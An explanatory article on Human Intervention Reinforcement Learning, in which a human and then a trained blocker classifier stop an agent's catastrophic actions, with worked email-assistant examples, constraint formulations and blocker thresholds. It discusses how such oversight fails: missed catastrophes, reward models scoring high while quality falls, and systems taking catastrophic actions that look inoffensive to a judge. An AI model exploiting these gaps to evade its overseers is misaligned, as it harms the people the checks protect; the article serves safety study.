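# Blocking catastrophic actions while an agent is still learning what humans want

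## Why learning by trial and error is a problem when some errors are unacceptable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the results. Over many attempts its behavior shifts toward whatever earned more reward. Agents trained this way play Atari and board games and control simulated robots, and the method is now a standard part of training chatbots. A bad attempt does no harm in a game, but it may do serious harm on a real task, and an agent at the start of training cannot tell which attempts are dangerous. One remedy is an overseer who checks each action before it takes effect and blocks the dangerous ones. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), in which a human does the blocking first and a classifier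 trained on the human's decisions then takes over.

### States, actions and rewards

For an email assistant in training, the state is everything that affects what happens next, including the inbox, the thread, the calendar and the draft so far. An action is one move, such as sending the draft, archiving a message or forwarding a file. The reward might be +1 when the user is happy with a reply and −1 when the user has to apologize for it. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, usually by giving each available action a probability. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one working day.

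Researchers model such an environment as a Markov decision process, a tuple $M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\mathcal{R}(s, a)$ gives the reward. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A real assistant sees less than the full state. For example, it cannot see what the recipient already knows. So *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy over the whole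 history of actions and observations.

The assistant starts out knowing neither $\mathcal{T}$ nor $\mathcal{R}$ and must learn them by exploring. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes exploration as taking actions that don't seem ideal given current information but that help the agent learn about its environment. One common method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with some small probability ε. If the assistant takes 1,000 actions a day and ε is 0.01, about ten of them are random, and the options include "forward this file to the whole address book" as well as "archive". Another method, R-max, treats untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise. Neither method includes any means of avoiding dangerous actions. More sophisticated exploration could even be worse, because a coherent bad plan can do more harm than scattered random actions.

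### Having to try a thing to learn about it

How dangerous exploration is depends partly on what the agent learns from it. A model-free agent learns directly which actions bring high reward, without learning how the environment works. A model-based agent learns an estimate of $\mathcal{T}$ and uses it to predict what an action would lead to before taking it.

Suppose the assistant is model-free and has never sent a confidential file outside the company. Nothing in its experience distinguishes that action from sending any other attachment. Saunders and colleagues argue that it will not avoid the action until it has tried it, or something similar, and been penalized. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that a self-driving car penalized for running people over would likewise have to do so many times before it learned not to.

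A model-based assistant could do better. It might learn from harmless mail that outsiders pass on what they receive, and so predict a leak without ever having caused one. Saunders and colleagues compare this to chemists, who know to avoid certain chemicals even if nobody has ever come into contact with them. But this helps only to the extent that the learned model is accurate about situations the agent has not encountered.

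Learning theory mostly avoids this problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable. According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the usual assumption is either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent is reset at the start of each episode. Theorists then measure success by average regret, the agent's shortfall per step against a good policy, so a single terrible mistake has almost no effect on a long enough average. Plaut and his co-authors instead use the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is the product $\prod_t \mu_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the chance of getting through step $t$ without one. For example, an assistant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per email has only about a 37% chance of sending 10,000 emails without one.

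Without the assumption that mistakes are recoverable, an agent that learns alone cannot be guaranteed to perform well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing tells them apart beforehand. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a broader result about agents that explore enough to become optimal eventually in any computable environment. Assuming that the true environment offers no near-maximal reward forever, every conceivable event either happens to such an agent or becomes permanently inaccessible, with probability 1. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up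 either destroyed or so constrained that it could not destroy itself. No practical email assistant explores that thoroughly, so the theorem does not predict what will happen to one, but it does show that we cannot rely on enough exploration to eventually make an agent safe.

### Rewards learned from human judgment

Unlike an Atari game, answering email doesn't come with a score, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a good reply. The common solution is to learn the reward from human judgments. People compare or rate samples of behavior, and developers fit a reward model to those judgments, which is a learned function that predicts how much humans would approve of a behavior. The agent trains on the reward model's output.

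Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran these parts side by side. The agent acted in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. Supervised learning then adjusted a neural network $\hat{r}$ to fit their choices. For clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

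$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat{r}(\sigma^2)},$$

where each sum runs over the steps of a clip. If the first clip's total is higher by 2, the prediction is about 88%. Training minimizes the cross-entropy between these predictions and the actual choices, which penalizes the network most when it was confident and wrong. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the runs with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

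*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the typical training sequence for language models. The model first imitates example replies. People then compare pairs of its replies, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores more highly.

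Judging so little of the behavior saves labor, but it leaves the reward model unreliable where its errors are most dangerous. Machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like their training data. Leike and colleagues point out that a reward model has to be accurate even on states the agent has never visited, because it has to discourage the agent from going to the bad ones. Early in training, the agent has visited very few states. People have compared clips of the assistant's clumsy first replies to meeting requests, but not a clip in which it mails the payroll file to a stranger, because it hasn't done that yet. The reward model will still output a number for that action by extrapolating. Networks built from the usual piecewise-linear units extrapolate linearly far from their data, so the estimate can grow toward plus or minus infinity as inputs become more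 extreme.

To guard against a bad start, Christiano and colleagues collected the first comparisons from an untrained policy. For Atari, they also trained the reward model for 200 epochs before the agent began learning from it, to reduce the chance that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy. They kept asking for comparisons throughout training. When they used only comparisons from the beginning, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the volleys went on forever.

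As training improves the policy, its replies stop resembling the ones people compared. Ackermann and colleagues show that if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the old replies generally don't yield the best reward model for the new ones. The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality that people see stops improving or declines. Developers usually penalize the policy for drifting far from its starting point, which prevents the extreme cases.

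A reward does not always become unreliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a reward that stayed well calibrated on 25,600 samples per run from a changing policy, and its average never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But that experiment lasted 100 training steps and graded answers against a key, and wrong answers harmed no one. A reward that is well calibrated on average can also badly misjudge one rare email.

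### Outcomes to avoid altogether

Leike and colleagues list unacceptable outcomes as a separate challenge for reward modeling. They observed in 2018 that most research on deep reinforcement learning took place in simulation, where the worst case is having to restart the program. On real tasks, some outcomes are so costly that the agent must avoid them altogether. There are emails a personal assistant should never write. A robot could break its own hardware or injure someone nearby, and a cooking robot could use poisonous ingredients.

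They see two difficulties. Every complex task has unknown parts that the agent must explore, so it needs to learn about unsafe states without visiting them. It must also stay safe under perturbation. For example, an assistant may have learned that salary data stays inside the company and still leak it after a merger changes which addresses count as inside. This is distribution shift, a change between the situations a model was trained on and those it later encounters. The perturbation could also be a message that an outsider crafts to mislead the assistant. Solving the exploration problem would not solve this one, because the agent has already learned the rule and fails to apply it.

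Perturbation is hard to guard against partly because learned systems often give no sign that an input is unlike their training data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites speech recognizers trained on clean audio, which do very poorly on noisy audio, often with high confidence in their wrong answers. A safety check that relies on a trained model, such as an overseer that is itself a trained model, can also fail without warning.

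### Judging an action after it happens, or before

When people compare clips of an agent's behavior, they judge something that has already happened. Leike and colleagues call such feedback "only reactive", and collecting more of it doesn't change that. If the assistant emails out the payroll file, a person who marks that clip as the worse of two makes a repeat less likely, but the file has already been sent. An overseer who sees the proposed email beforehand can stop it from being sent even once.

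Feedback after the act is better in most other respects. The evaluator can see what the action led to, and people can review the record at any speed and divide it among themselves. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds on an average comparison, and the agent did not have to wait for them. An overseer who intervenes has to be present for every action that might be dangerous, keep up with the agent, and predict the harm from only the situation and the proposed action. Saunders and colleagues accept that this excludes tasks that are intrinsically fast. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders says that even safety drivers in self-driving cars can find it difficult to notice trouble and react in time.

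Email is easier to oversee because a draft can usually sit in the outbox for a few minutes. But the overseer can block only what looks bad in advance. An overseer who has never read a contract will let through a polite sentence that breaches it, and will learn of the breach only from a complaint a week later. So intervention suits the few recognizable errors that must not happen even once, while an assistant can use comparisons to learn tone, brevity and the many other qualities it can get wrong for a while without serious harm.

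### Practice in simulation

Learning from feedback after an accident is safe if the accident is staged. A carmaker can let a car in training crash on a private road with dummies aboard, or developers can let the catastrophe happen in a simulator. Robots can train safely in simulation before deployment, as *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes, but every simulator is an approximation, and some difference from the real world always remains. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every robot policy tested succeeded more often in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Among matched episodes that had different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 succeeded only in reality. Much of the trouble on one group of tasks came from a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality than in the simulator.

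A simulator for an email assistant has to imitate people. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues judged this infeasible for many tasks because it is hard to simulate how a person would change strategy in response to an AI system. They also noted that tasks involving people are the most safety-critical. Developers now train assistants against language models that play the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes this practice and growing evidence that the simulated users are too predictable and cooperative.

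*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. The simulated users gave complete information up front and seldom pushed back when the agent erred, which inflated the agent's success rate. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used a divergence score on which 0 means identical behavior. On coding tasks, two matched groups of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest of 24 simulators differed from real users by 0.246. Larger models were not reliably closer to real users.

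The strongest models in that comparison were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer ones may do better. But these simulators leave out frustrated and vague people, and a wrong email plausibly does the most harm with them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommends learning about danger in simulation and then exploring conservatively in the real world, where some exploration will probably always be necessary.

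### Starting from human examples

Imitation learning skips the random beginning. The assistant would first train on a careful secretary's sent mail, so its early proposals would be much safer than random ones. But the survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that the examples cover only the states the demonstrator reached, not those the learner's own errors lead to. A small slip puts the learner somewhere unfamiliar, where another slip is more likely. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, as in steering, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Errors appear to compound less when actions are discrete, as when an assistant chooses among words and buttons, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), and a change to the training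 loss may stop them from growing with task length at all.

Even when an agent learns by imitating a person, one deviation from that person's behavior can be enough to cause an unacceptable outcome. Developers also rarely want to stop at imitation, since even a perfect imitator is only as good as the person it imitates. To do better, they fine-tune the imitator with reinforcement learning, which can introduce catastrophic behavior that the imitator never showed. Developers usually train language models in this order, with imitation first and optimization against a learned reward last. Saunders and colleagues therefore value imitation mainly as a safer starting point for an agent whose actions an overseer still checks.

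## What counts as a catastrophic action

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training, and they deliberately leave the rest of the definition to the overseer. Other researchers define catastrophe by the harm done, the state the agent ends up in, or how bad the outcome is. All of these definitions include obvious cases, such as hitting a pedestrian, but they differ on others.

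### Definitions of catastrophe

Paul Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) gives an early definition of a catastrophe as an event so bad that we won't let it happen even once. Each episode leaves a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and an oracle, such as a quality-assurance analyst, decides whether the transcript is catastrophic. The oracle should mark a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones that we have a right to expect it to handle. This rules out a car that hits someone who fell from a bridge a meter ahead of it, because the car made no bad decision, and a car that crashes in a simulator where walls appear out of nowhere, because its observations weren't plausible.

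A commenter on the post explained why the oracle may have to consider the agent's decisions. If the oracle judged only outcomes and the environment could do anything, some environments would produce the bad outcome whatever the agent did, so no agent could be safe. The oracle could instead judge whether the agent's actions were knowably going to cause something bad.

Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors, crashed robotic vehicles, discriminatory sentencing and society-wide disasters. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) defines avoidable catastrophes as states that, according to prior knowledge, an optimal policy should visit rarely or never. Leike and colleagues define unacceptable outcomes by their cost.

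An action can be a catastrophe under one of these definitions but not the other. In experiments with the Atari game Pong, Saunders and colleagues counted it as a catastrophe if the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. Nothing irreparable happens there, and the ordinary game gives no incentive to stay away, so an optimal player might go there often. It is a catastrophe only because the overseer decided it was. Conversely, if an overseer approves an email that does irreparable harm, Plaut and his co-authors would count that as a catastrophe, but under the overseer's definition the action was acceptable.

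Lipton's criterion is looser because "rarely" allows exceptions. It also covers states that are merely useless, such as a dead end in a maze, since an optimal policy avoids those too. Lipton and colleagues assume that the designers already know which states are catastrophic, and in their experiments they count every lost life as a catastrophe.

The overseer's definition is useful for blocking because it applies to an action before anyone knows the result. Even with the words "under any circumstances", the overseer judges an action together with the state in which the agent proposes it. Mailing the payroll file is routine when it goes to the company's accountant, but not when it goes to a stranger. The phrase rules out excuses, such as that the agent is new or would learn something useful from the mistake.

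### Poor actions and catastrophic actions

Most bad actions are not catastrophic. Saunders and colleagues would tolerate a car that drives too slowly while it learns, but not one that hits pedestrians.

The reward often doesn't reflect this difference. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents in CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps toward a coin. In their version, an episode ended with a reward of −5 whether the agent ran out of time or fell into lava. They still counted the two separately, treating running out of time as an acceptable failure and falling into lava as a catastrophe.

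If an overseer blocked every clumsy reply an email assistant wrote, the assistant would get almost nothing done and the overseer would spend its attention on trivial cases. The number of actions that should be banned also depends on the task. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent choosing music has fewer opportunities to do damage than one cleaning a room.

### A ban and a limit on expected cost

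Much research on safe reinforcement learning uses a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function $c$ to the reward function. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common forms of the constraint. One of the most popular is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma_r^h\, r(s_h, a_h)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma_c^h\, c(s_h, a_h)\right] \le \xi.$$

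Here $h$ counts the steps of an episode, $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_c$ are the discount factors for reward and cost, each cost lies between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is the threshold. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all possible outcomes when the agent follows policy $\pi$.

Suppose that leaking a confidential file costs 1, that everything else costs 0, and that an episode is one working day. Ignore discounting and set $\xi$ to 0.01. An assistant that leaks one file every 100 days satisfies the constraint. So does an assistant that leaks 50 files on a single day out of every 5,000. A ban permits neither. Wachi and colleagues write a constraint of that kind as

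$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[c(s_h, a_h) \le \xi\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every step } h,$$

which, with $\xi = 0$, means that the agent never leaks a file. Researchers have used this form for planetary exploration and medical treatment, where they want the agent to be safe even while it learns.

The expected-cost version allows some leaks because its threshold is above zero. Setting $\xi$ to 0 would also forbid every leak, provided costs are never negative, because such costs can average zero only if they are all zero. If some costs are negative, they can offset the cost of a leak even when the threshold is zero. This happens in the training of language models. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined a common setup in which a learned cost model scores each reply and the average score must not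 exceed zero. A reply counts as safe if its score is zero or below. If one reply scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second reply is unsafe.

Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation" and observed it in a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, though nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Their remedy replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so that the −10 counts as 0, the average becomes 2.5, and safe replies can no longer offset unsafe ones. This reduced the number of unsafe replies, but the method penalizes violations without ruling them out. They consider it extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to find a model that meets the limit on every reply.

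Another type of constraint limits the chance that an episode contains any violation. That chance is never larger than the expected number of violations, so a limit on the expected number also limits the chance. When violations cluster, the chance can be much smaller than the expected number. Both assistants in the example leak 0.01 files a day on average, but the one that leaks 50 at a time has a 0.02% chance of leaking anything on a given day, compared with 1% for the other.

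In short episodes of routine work, expected cost is often the right measure, because delays, wear on a robot's joints and clumsy replies add up, while no single one matters much. A ban suits harms that are unacceptable even once, but an agent that doesn't yet know $c$ can't work out how to obey the ban from its formula alone. Plaut and colleagues discuss two algorithms that guarantee compliance with constraints unknown at the start. Both assume that the agent begins with a policy known to be safe, is periodically reset, and can observe the costs. If an overseer judges $c$ for one proposed action at a time, the agent doesn't need that starting policy.

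### Which action should the overseer have blocked?

Blocking prevents a catastrophe only if some safe action is still available. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if the agent can avert it by changing course just before it happens. In Pong, for example, the overseer can wait until the paddle is right above the forbidden zone, then block "down" and send "up" instead. Losing a point is different, because the decisive error often came hundreds of frames earlier. By the time the ball is about to pass the paddle, blocking may no longer help. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments, and they expect their scheme to be more useful for those.

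In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a safety violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. The overseer therefore has to block any action that would take the agent from a recoverable state into an irrecoverable one. An engineer can usually list the violations, such as collisions, but listing the irrecoverable states is harder because it requires knowing how the environment responds to actions.

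The definition of a safe state varies between papers. Thomas and colleagues count irrecoverable states as unsafe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "safe" for any state in which the failure has not happened yet, and "viable" for states from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. Under the second paper's definitions, a car rolling down a slope with an engine too weak to climb back is safe but not viable.

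In the game CoinRun, the character can jump and land in lava a few steps later. Kenton and colleagues note that the character can't avoid the lava once it is in mid-air, so the overseer should have blocked the jump itself. That requires judging where the jump will end. Blocking every jump near lava would be easier, but it would also stop the jumps that clear it. If a blocker's training examples marked only the last move before the lava, it would learn to block moves that no longer make any difference. Lipton and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a model that predicts danger a set number of steps ahead. When that number was too small, the model predicted danger only in states where catastrophe was already inevitable, and it seemed not to help.

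*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car traveling at 80 km/h one meter from a curb. The car will hit the curb even under maximum braking, though the same speed would be safe a kilometer away. If hard braking slows the car by 8 meters per second every second, it needs about 31 meters and 2.8 seconds to stop. Any action other than hard braking at 31 meters makes the crash unavoidable, so this is the last point at which blocking an action can prevent it. A human overseer who takes a second to react has to decide at about 53 meters. The overseer also has to apply the brakes rather than just block the accelerator, because a coasting car would still hit the curb.

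Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 meters ahead of the car. The overseer should have blocked the decision to drive at 80 km/h on that street before anyone was in view. At 50 km/h, the car could stop in about 12 meters if it braked at once. Thomas and colleagues' definition doesn't quite cover this case because it assumes that each action has one certain result. A car driving past a row of vans at 80 km/h will probably pass safely, so the overseer has to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

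**The email whose harm appears weeks later.** The assistant emails a customer an offer of exclusive rights to a product. Three weeks later an earlier customer, who already holds those rights, sues. The overseer should have blocked the offer and could easily have stopped the draft while it was in the outbox, but no harm looked imminent. A second email could still have withdrawn the offer before the customer accepted it, but nobody knew there was anything to repair.

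Looking a little further ahead would not solve this. Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation follows an irrecoverable state within a limited number of steps, and in their experiments the agent looked ten steps ahead. At 1,000 actions per working day, the lawsuit comes about 15,000 actions after the email. Harm can also come from several emails together. Five messages to a journalist might each contain one harmless detail about an unannounced merger but together reveal it. The overseer should block the fifth message, but can recognize the problem only by remembering the other four.

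### Small chances over many steps

A ban on even one catastrophe becomes harder to keep as the number of steps grows. If each step has a chance $p$ of catastrophe, the chance of getting through $N$ steps without one is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

Saunders and colleagues mention 100 million timesteps as more training than a human could feasibly watch.

| Chance of catastrophe per step | Expected number of catastrophes | Chance of none |
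|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 0.005% |

The agent does not have to be this reliable by itself, because the overseer blocks most of the catastrophic actions it proposes. The rate of catastrophic actions is the rate at which the agent proposes them multiplied by the fraction the overseer misses. In the Pong experiment, the agent kept proposing a catastrophic action about once in every 100,000 frames, which would be about 1,000 proposals over 100 million frames. An overseer who misses one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of blocking them all, and one who misses one in 10,000 has a 90% chance.

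The chance of catastrophe per step is rarely constant. Plaut and colleagues allow for this by using the product of the per-step chances. The product holds even if the steps are not independent, because each chance is conditional on no earlier catastrophe. After the Pong agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between 1 in 1 billion and 0.3. Without an overseer, a single step at 0.3 carries about three times as much risk as 100 million steps at 1 in 1 billion.

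Developers also cannot easily measure chances this small, because they see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. If an agent completes 100 million steps without one, a 95% confidence bound still allows a chance of about 3 in 100 million per step. At that rate, the agent would have only about a 5% chance of completing another 100 million steps without a catastrophe.

### When the overseer is wrong

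If a catastrophic action is defined as whatever the overseer finds unacceptable, then what counts as catastrophic depends on what the overseer knows and how consistently they judge. Suppose an agent drafts an email offering a customer exclusive rights that an older customer already holds by contract. An overseer who has never seen that contract will approve the email. The offer then doesn't count as catastrophic, and developers could report zero catastrophes even while the older customer sues. The same overseer might also block an email in the morning and approve a nearly identical one at the end of a long shift.

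Saunders and colleagues labeled some actions inconsistently in the game Road Runner, and correcting their mistakes made the retrained blocker far more effective. A label can be mistaken only by some standard other than the overseer's decision, and here they had defined losing a life on the game's first level as a catastrophe beforehand. As agents improve, the overseer's ignorance may be a more serious problem than inconsistency. Christiano warns that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge, and argues that the judge should be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the system in training.

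The main reply is that the alternatives demand even more of people. Saunders and colleagues argue that writing a program in advance to recognize every dangerous action does not scale to complex domains where accidents are diverse. Recognizing danger is often much easier. A passenger who cannot drive can still see that the car is heading for a wall, and the overseers of the Atari agents did not need any skill at the games. Leike and colleagues similarly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They compare this to a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, which can take extremely long to find but is quick to check.

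Thinking about outcomes only partly helps the overseer, however, because the overseer has to judge an action before its outcome happens. Leike and colleagues also name exceptions to their assumption. Effects may be delayed, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem, and yes-or-no answers can be as hard to check as to produce. For example, if a colleague asks whether the company may publish a photograph and the assistant answers "yes", the overseer has to research the rights to know whether that answer is dangerous.

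The reply is therefore convincing for the Pong paddle but much weaker for the contract email. The overseer's judgment can define what counts as catastrophic when the danger is visible in the situation and the proposed action. Otherwise, it is better to treat that judgment as a fallible prediction of irreparable harm, which developers need to compare with what later happens.

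## How an overseer blocks actions and a learned blocker takes over

HIRL has three phases. A human watches a new agent and blocks its catastrophic actions. Developers then pause training and fit a classifier, called the blocker, to the human's decisions. When training resumes, the blocker checks every proposed action in the human's place. On Atari games, Saunders and colleagues spent about four and a half hours on human oversight and 12 to 24 hours on training with the blocker.

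The blocker keeps checking the agent's actions even after the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophic ones. An agent that explores at random may still propose a catastrophic action. It may also forget what it learned, because neural networks tend to lose earlier learning as they train on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The blocker doesn't forget in this way because developers stop training it after the handover.

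### Blocking an action

At each step, the overseer sees the state $s$ and the proposed action $a$ before the environment receives anything. If the action is acceptable, the overseer passes it on and the agent gets the ordinary reward. If it is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action $a^*$ instead and replaces the reward with a penalty $r^*$:

$$(\text{executed action},\ \text{reward}) = \begin{cases} (a,\ \mathcal{R}(s,a)) & \text{if the overseer passes } a, \\ (a^*,\ r^*) & \text{if the overseer blocks } a. \end{cases}$$

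The next state depends on the executed action. If an email assistant proposes to mail the payroll file to a stranger and the overseer saves the draft instead, the file stays inside the company, but the assistant still gets the penalty for trying to send it.

*Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides by Evans, one of the scheme's inventors, shows how blocking produces training data in Pong. When the human allows "down" in one frame and blocks it in a later one, the dataset gains the first frame with "down", labeled safe, and the second frame with "down", labeled catastrophic. Each decision to allow or block an action serves as its label, so the human does no separate labeling.

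None of this requires access to the agent's inner workings. HIRL takes that feature from *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. That paper puts a program between the agent and the environment and treats both as black boxes. The program can change the actions sent to the environment and the states and rewards sent to the agent. HIRL changes only the actions and rewards, so it works with both model-free and model-based agents. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, with this design, the agent can't ask the human informative questions and the human can't adapt the advice to what the agent has already learned.

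### Training the blocker

The blocker needs both the image and the proposed action as input, since in the same Pong frame "down" may be catastrophic and "up" safe. Saunders and colleagues used a convolutional neural network, which detects visual patterns by sliding small filters across an image. They appended the proposed action to the output of the filtering layers as a list of zeros with a 1 in that action's position. A few more layers converted this into a score between 0 and 1.

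The blocker received color images of 105 by 80 pixels, which showed more detail than the 42 by 42 grayscale images the Pong agent received. The blocker's network was tiny, with two convolutional layers of four filters each for Pong and four layers of 16 filters each for the other two games, Space Invaders and Road Runner.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss. If $y$ is 1 for an action the human blocked and 0 for one the human allowed, and $p$ is the network's score, the loss on one example is

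$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

A blocked action with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.01 adds about 4.6. But catastrophes are rare. In the Pong data only about one observation in 166 was catastrophic, so a network that classified everything as safe would have been right more than 99% of the time. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues gave the two classes equal total weight. As a side effect, the score no longer estimates the chance of catastrophe. With this weighting, if one example in 166 is catastrophic, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true chance of only about 0.6%.

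For those two games, they also looked for labeling mistakes by reviewing episodes and checking frames where the blocker disagreed with the human. Checking disagreements takes little effort, but it won't reveal a mistake the human made consistently, because the blocker will have learned to make it too.

### Choosing how cautious the blocker should be

The loss penalizes a miss and an equally confident false alarm equally, but a miss is far worse here. Saunders and colleagues therefore set a threshold after training and had the blocker stop every action whose score exceeded it. Developers can start with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raise it until the agent can learn the task.

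The scores below are invented. They show what a blocker for the email assistant might do with seven proposed actions at three thresholds.

| Proposed action | Human's label | Score (invented) | Threshold 0.02 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll file to a stranger | catastrophic | 0.97 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Client list to a competitor | catastrophic | 0.62 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
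| Contract to the wrong Dr. Lee | catastrophic | 0.08 | blocked | blocked | miss |
| Payroll file to the accountant | safe | 0.71 | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm |
| Price list to a new customer | safe | 0.30 | false alarm | false alarm | passed |
| Reply to a meeting request | safe | 0.04 | false alarm | passed | passed |
| Archive a newsletter | safe | 0.01 | passed | passed | passed |
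| **Misses / false alarms** | | | **0 / 3** | **0 / 2** | **1 / 1** |

At a threshold of 0.02, the assistant can archive newsletters and do nothing else on the list. At 0.05 it can also answer meeting requests, and the blocker still stops all three catastrophes. At 0.50, a natural default for a classifier, the blocker lets the contract go to the wrong person. At all three thresholds, it stops the assistant from sending the payroll file to the accountant. A threshold above 0.71 would allow that email, but it would also let the client list go to the competitor. Only a better classifier could separate those two cases, perhaps one trained on more examples of payroll emails.

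Developers can check without causing a catastrophe whether a threshold is too high, by testing it against the catastrophes that the human already blocked. Saunders and colleagues chose their threshold this way. But a new kind of catastrophe might score 0.03, and the table wouldn't show it.

Evans plots a trained blocker's scores over one game of Pong against the paddle's distance from the forbidden zone. On that scale, the human had never let the paddle get below 20, so the blocker had no training examples there. It needed to block "down" just above 20, but not much beyond 23, where blocking would have restricted the agent unnecessarily. Below 20, it still blocked every "down" move, though with declining scores. It also blocked most "up" moves there, which was pointless because "up" led away from the forbidden zone.

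Abel and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealized overseer that can estimate the long-run value of every action to within $\beta$ and blocks any action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest. It never blocks the best action, because at worst that action's estimate is $\beta$ too low and a rival's is $\beta$ too high. Any action it allows is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best one, although losses from several such actions can add up. The rule protects against catastrophe only if catastrophic actions are more than $4\beta$ worse than the best, so an overseer with rough estimates can prevent disasters but not small mistakes.

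### What to do instead of the blocked action

The environment needs an action at every step, so an overseer who blocks one must also supply a replacement. Ideally the blocker would learn to imitate the human's replacements too, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules. In Pong, the human chose "up" as the replacement for every blocked action. A human can also write a lookup table of replacements for blocked actions. The Space Invaders rule worked like such a table, keeping the agent's movement but removing the shot, so "right and fire" became "right". In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again and received a penalty for each blocked choice. The researchers never blocked the action with the lowest blocker score, so the agent always had at least one action available.

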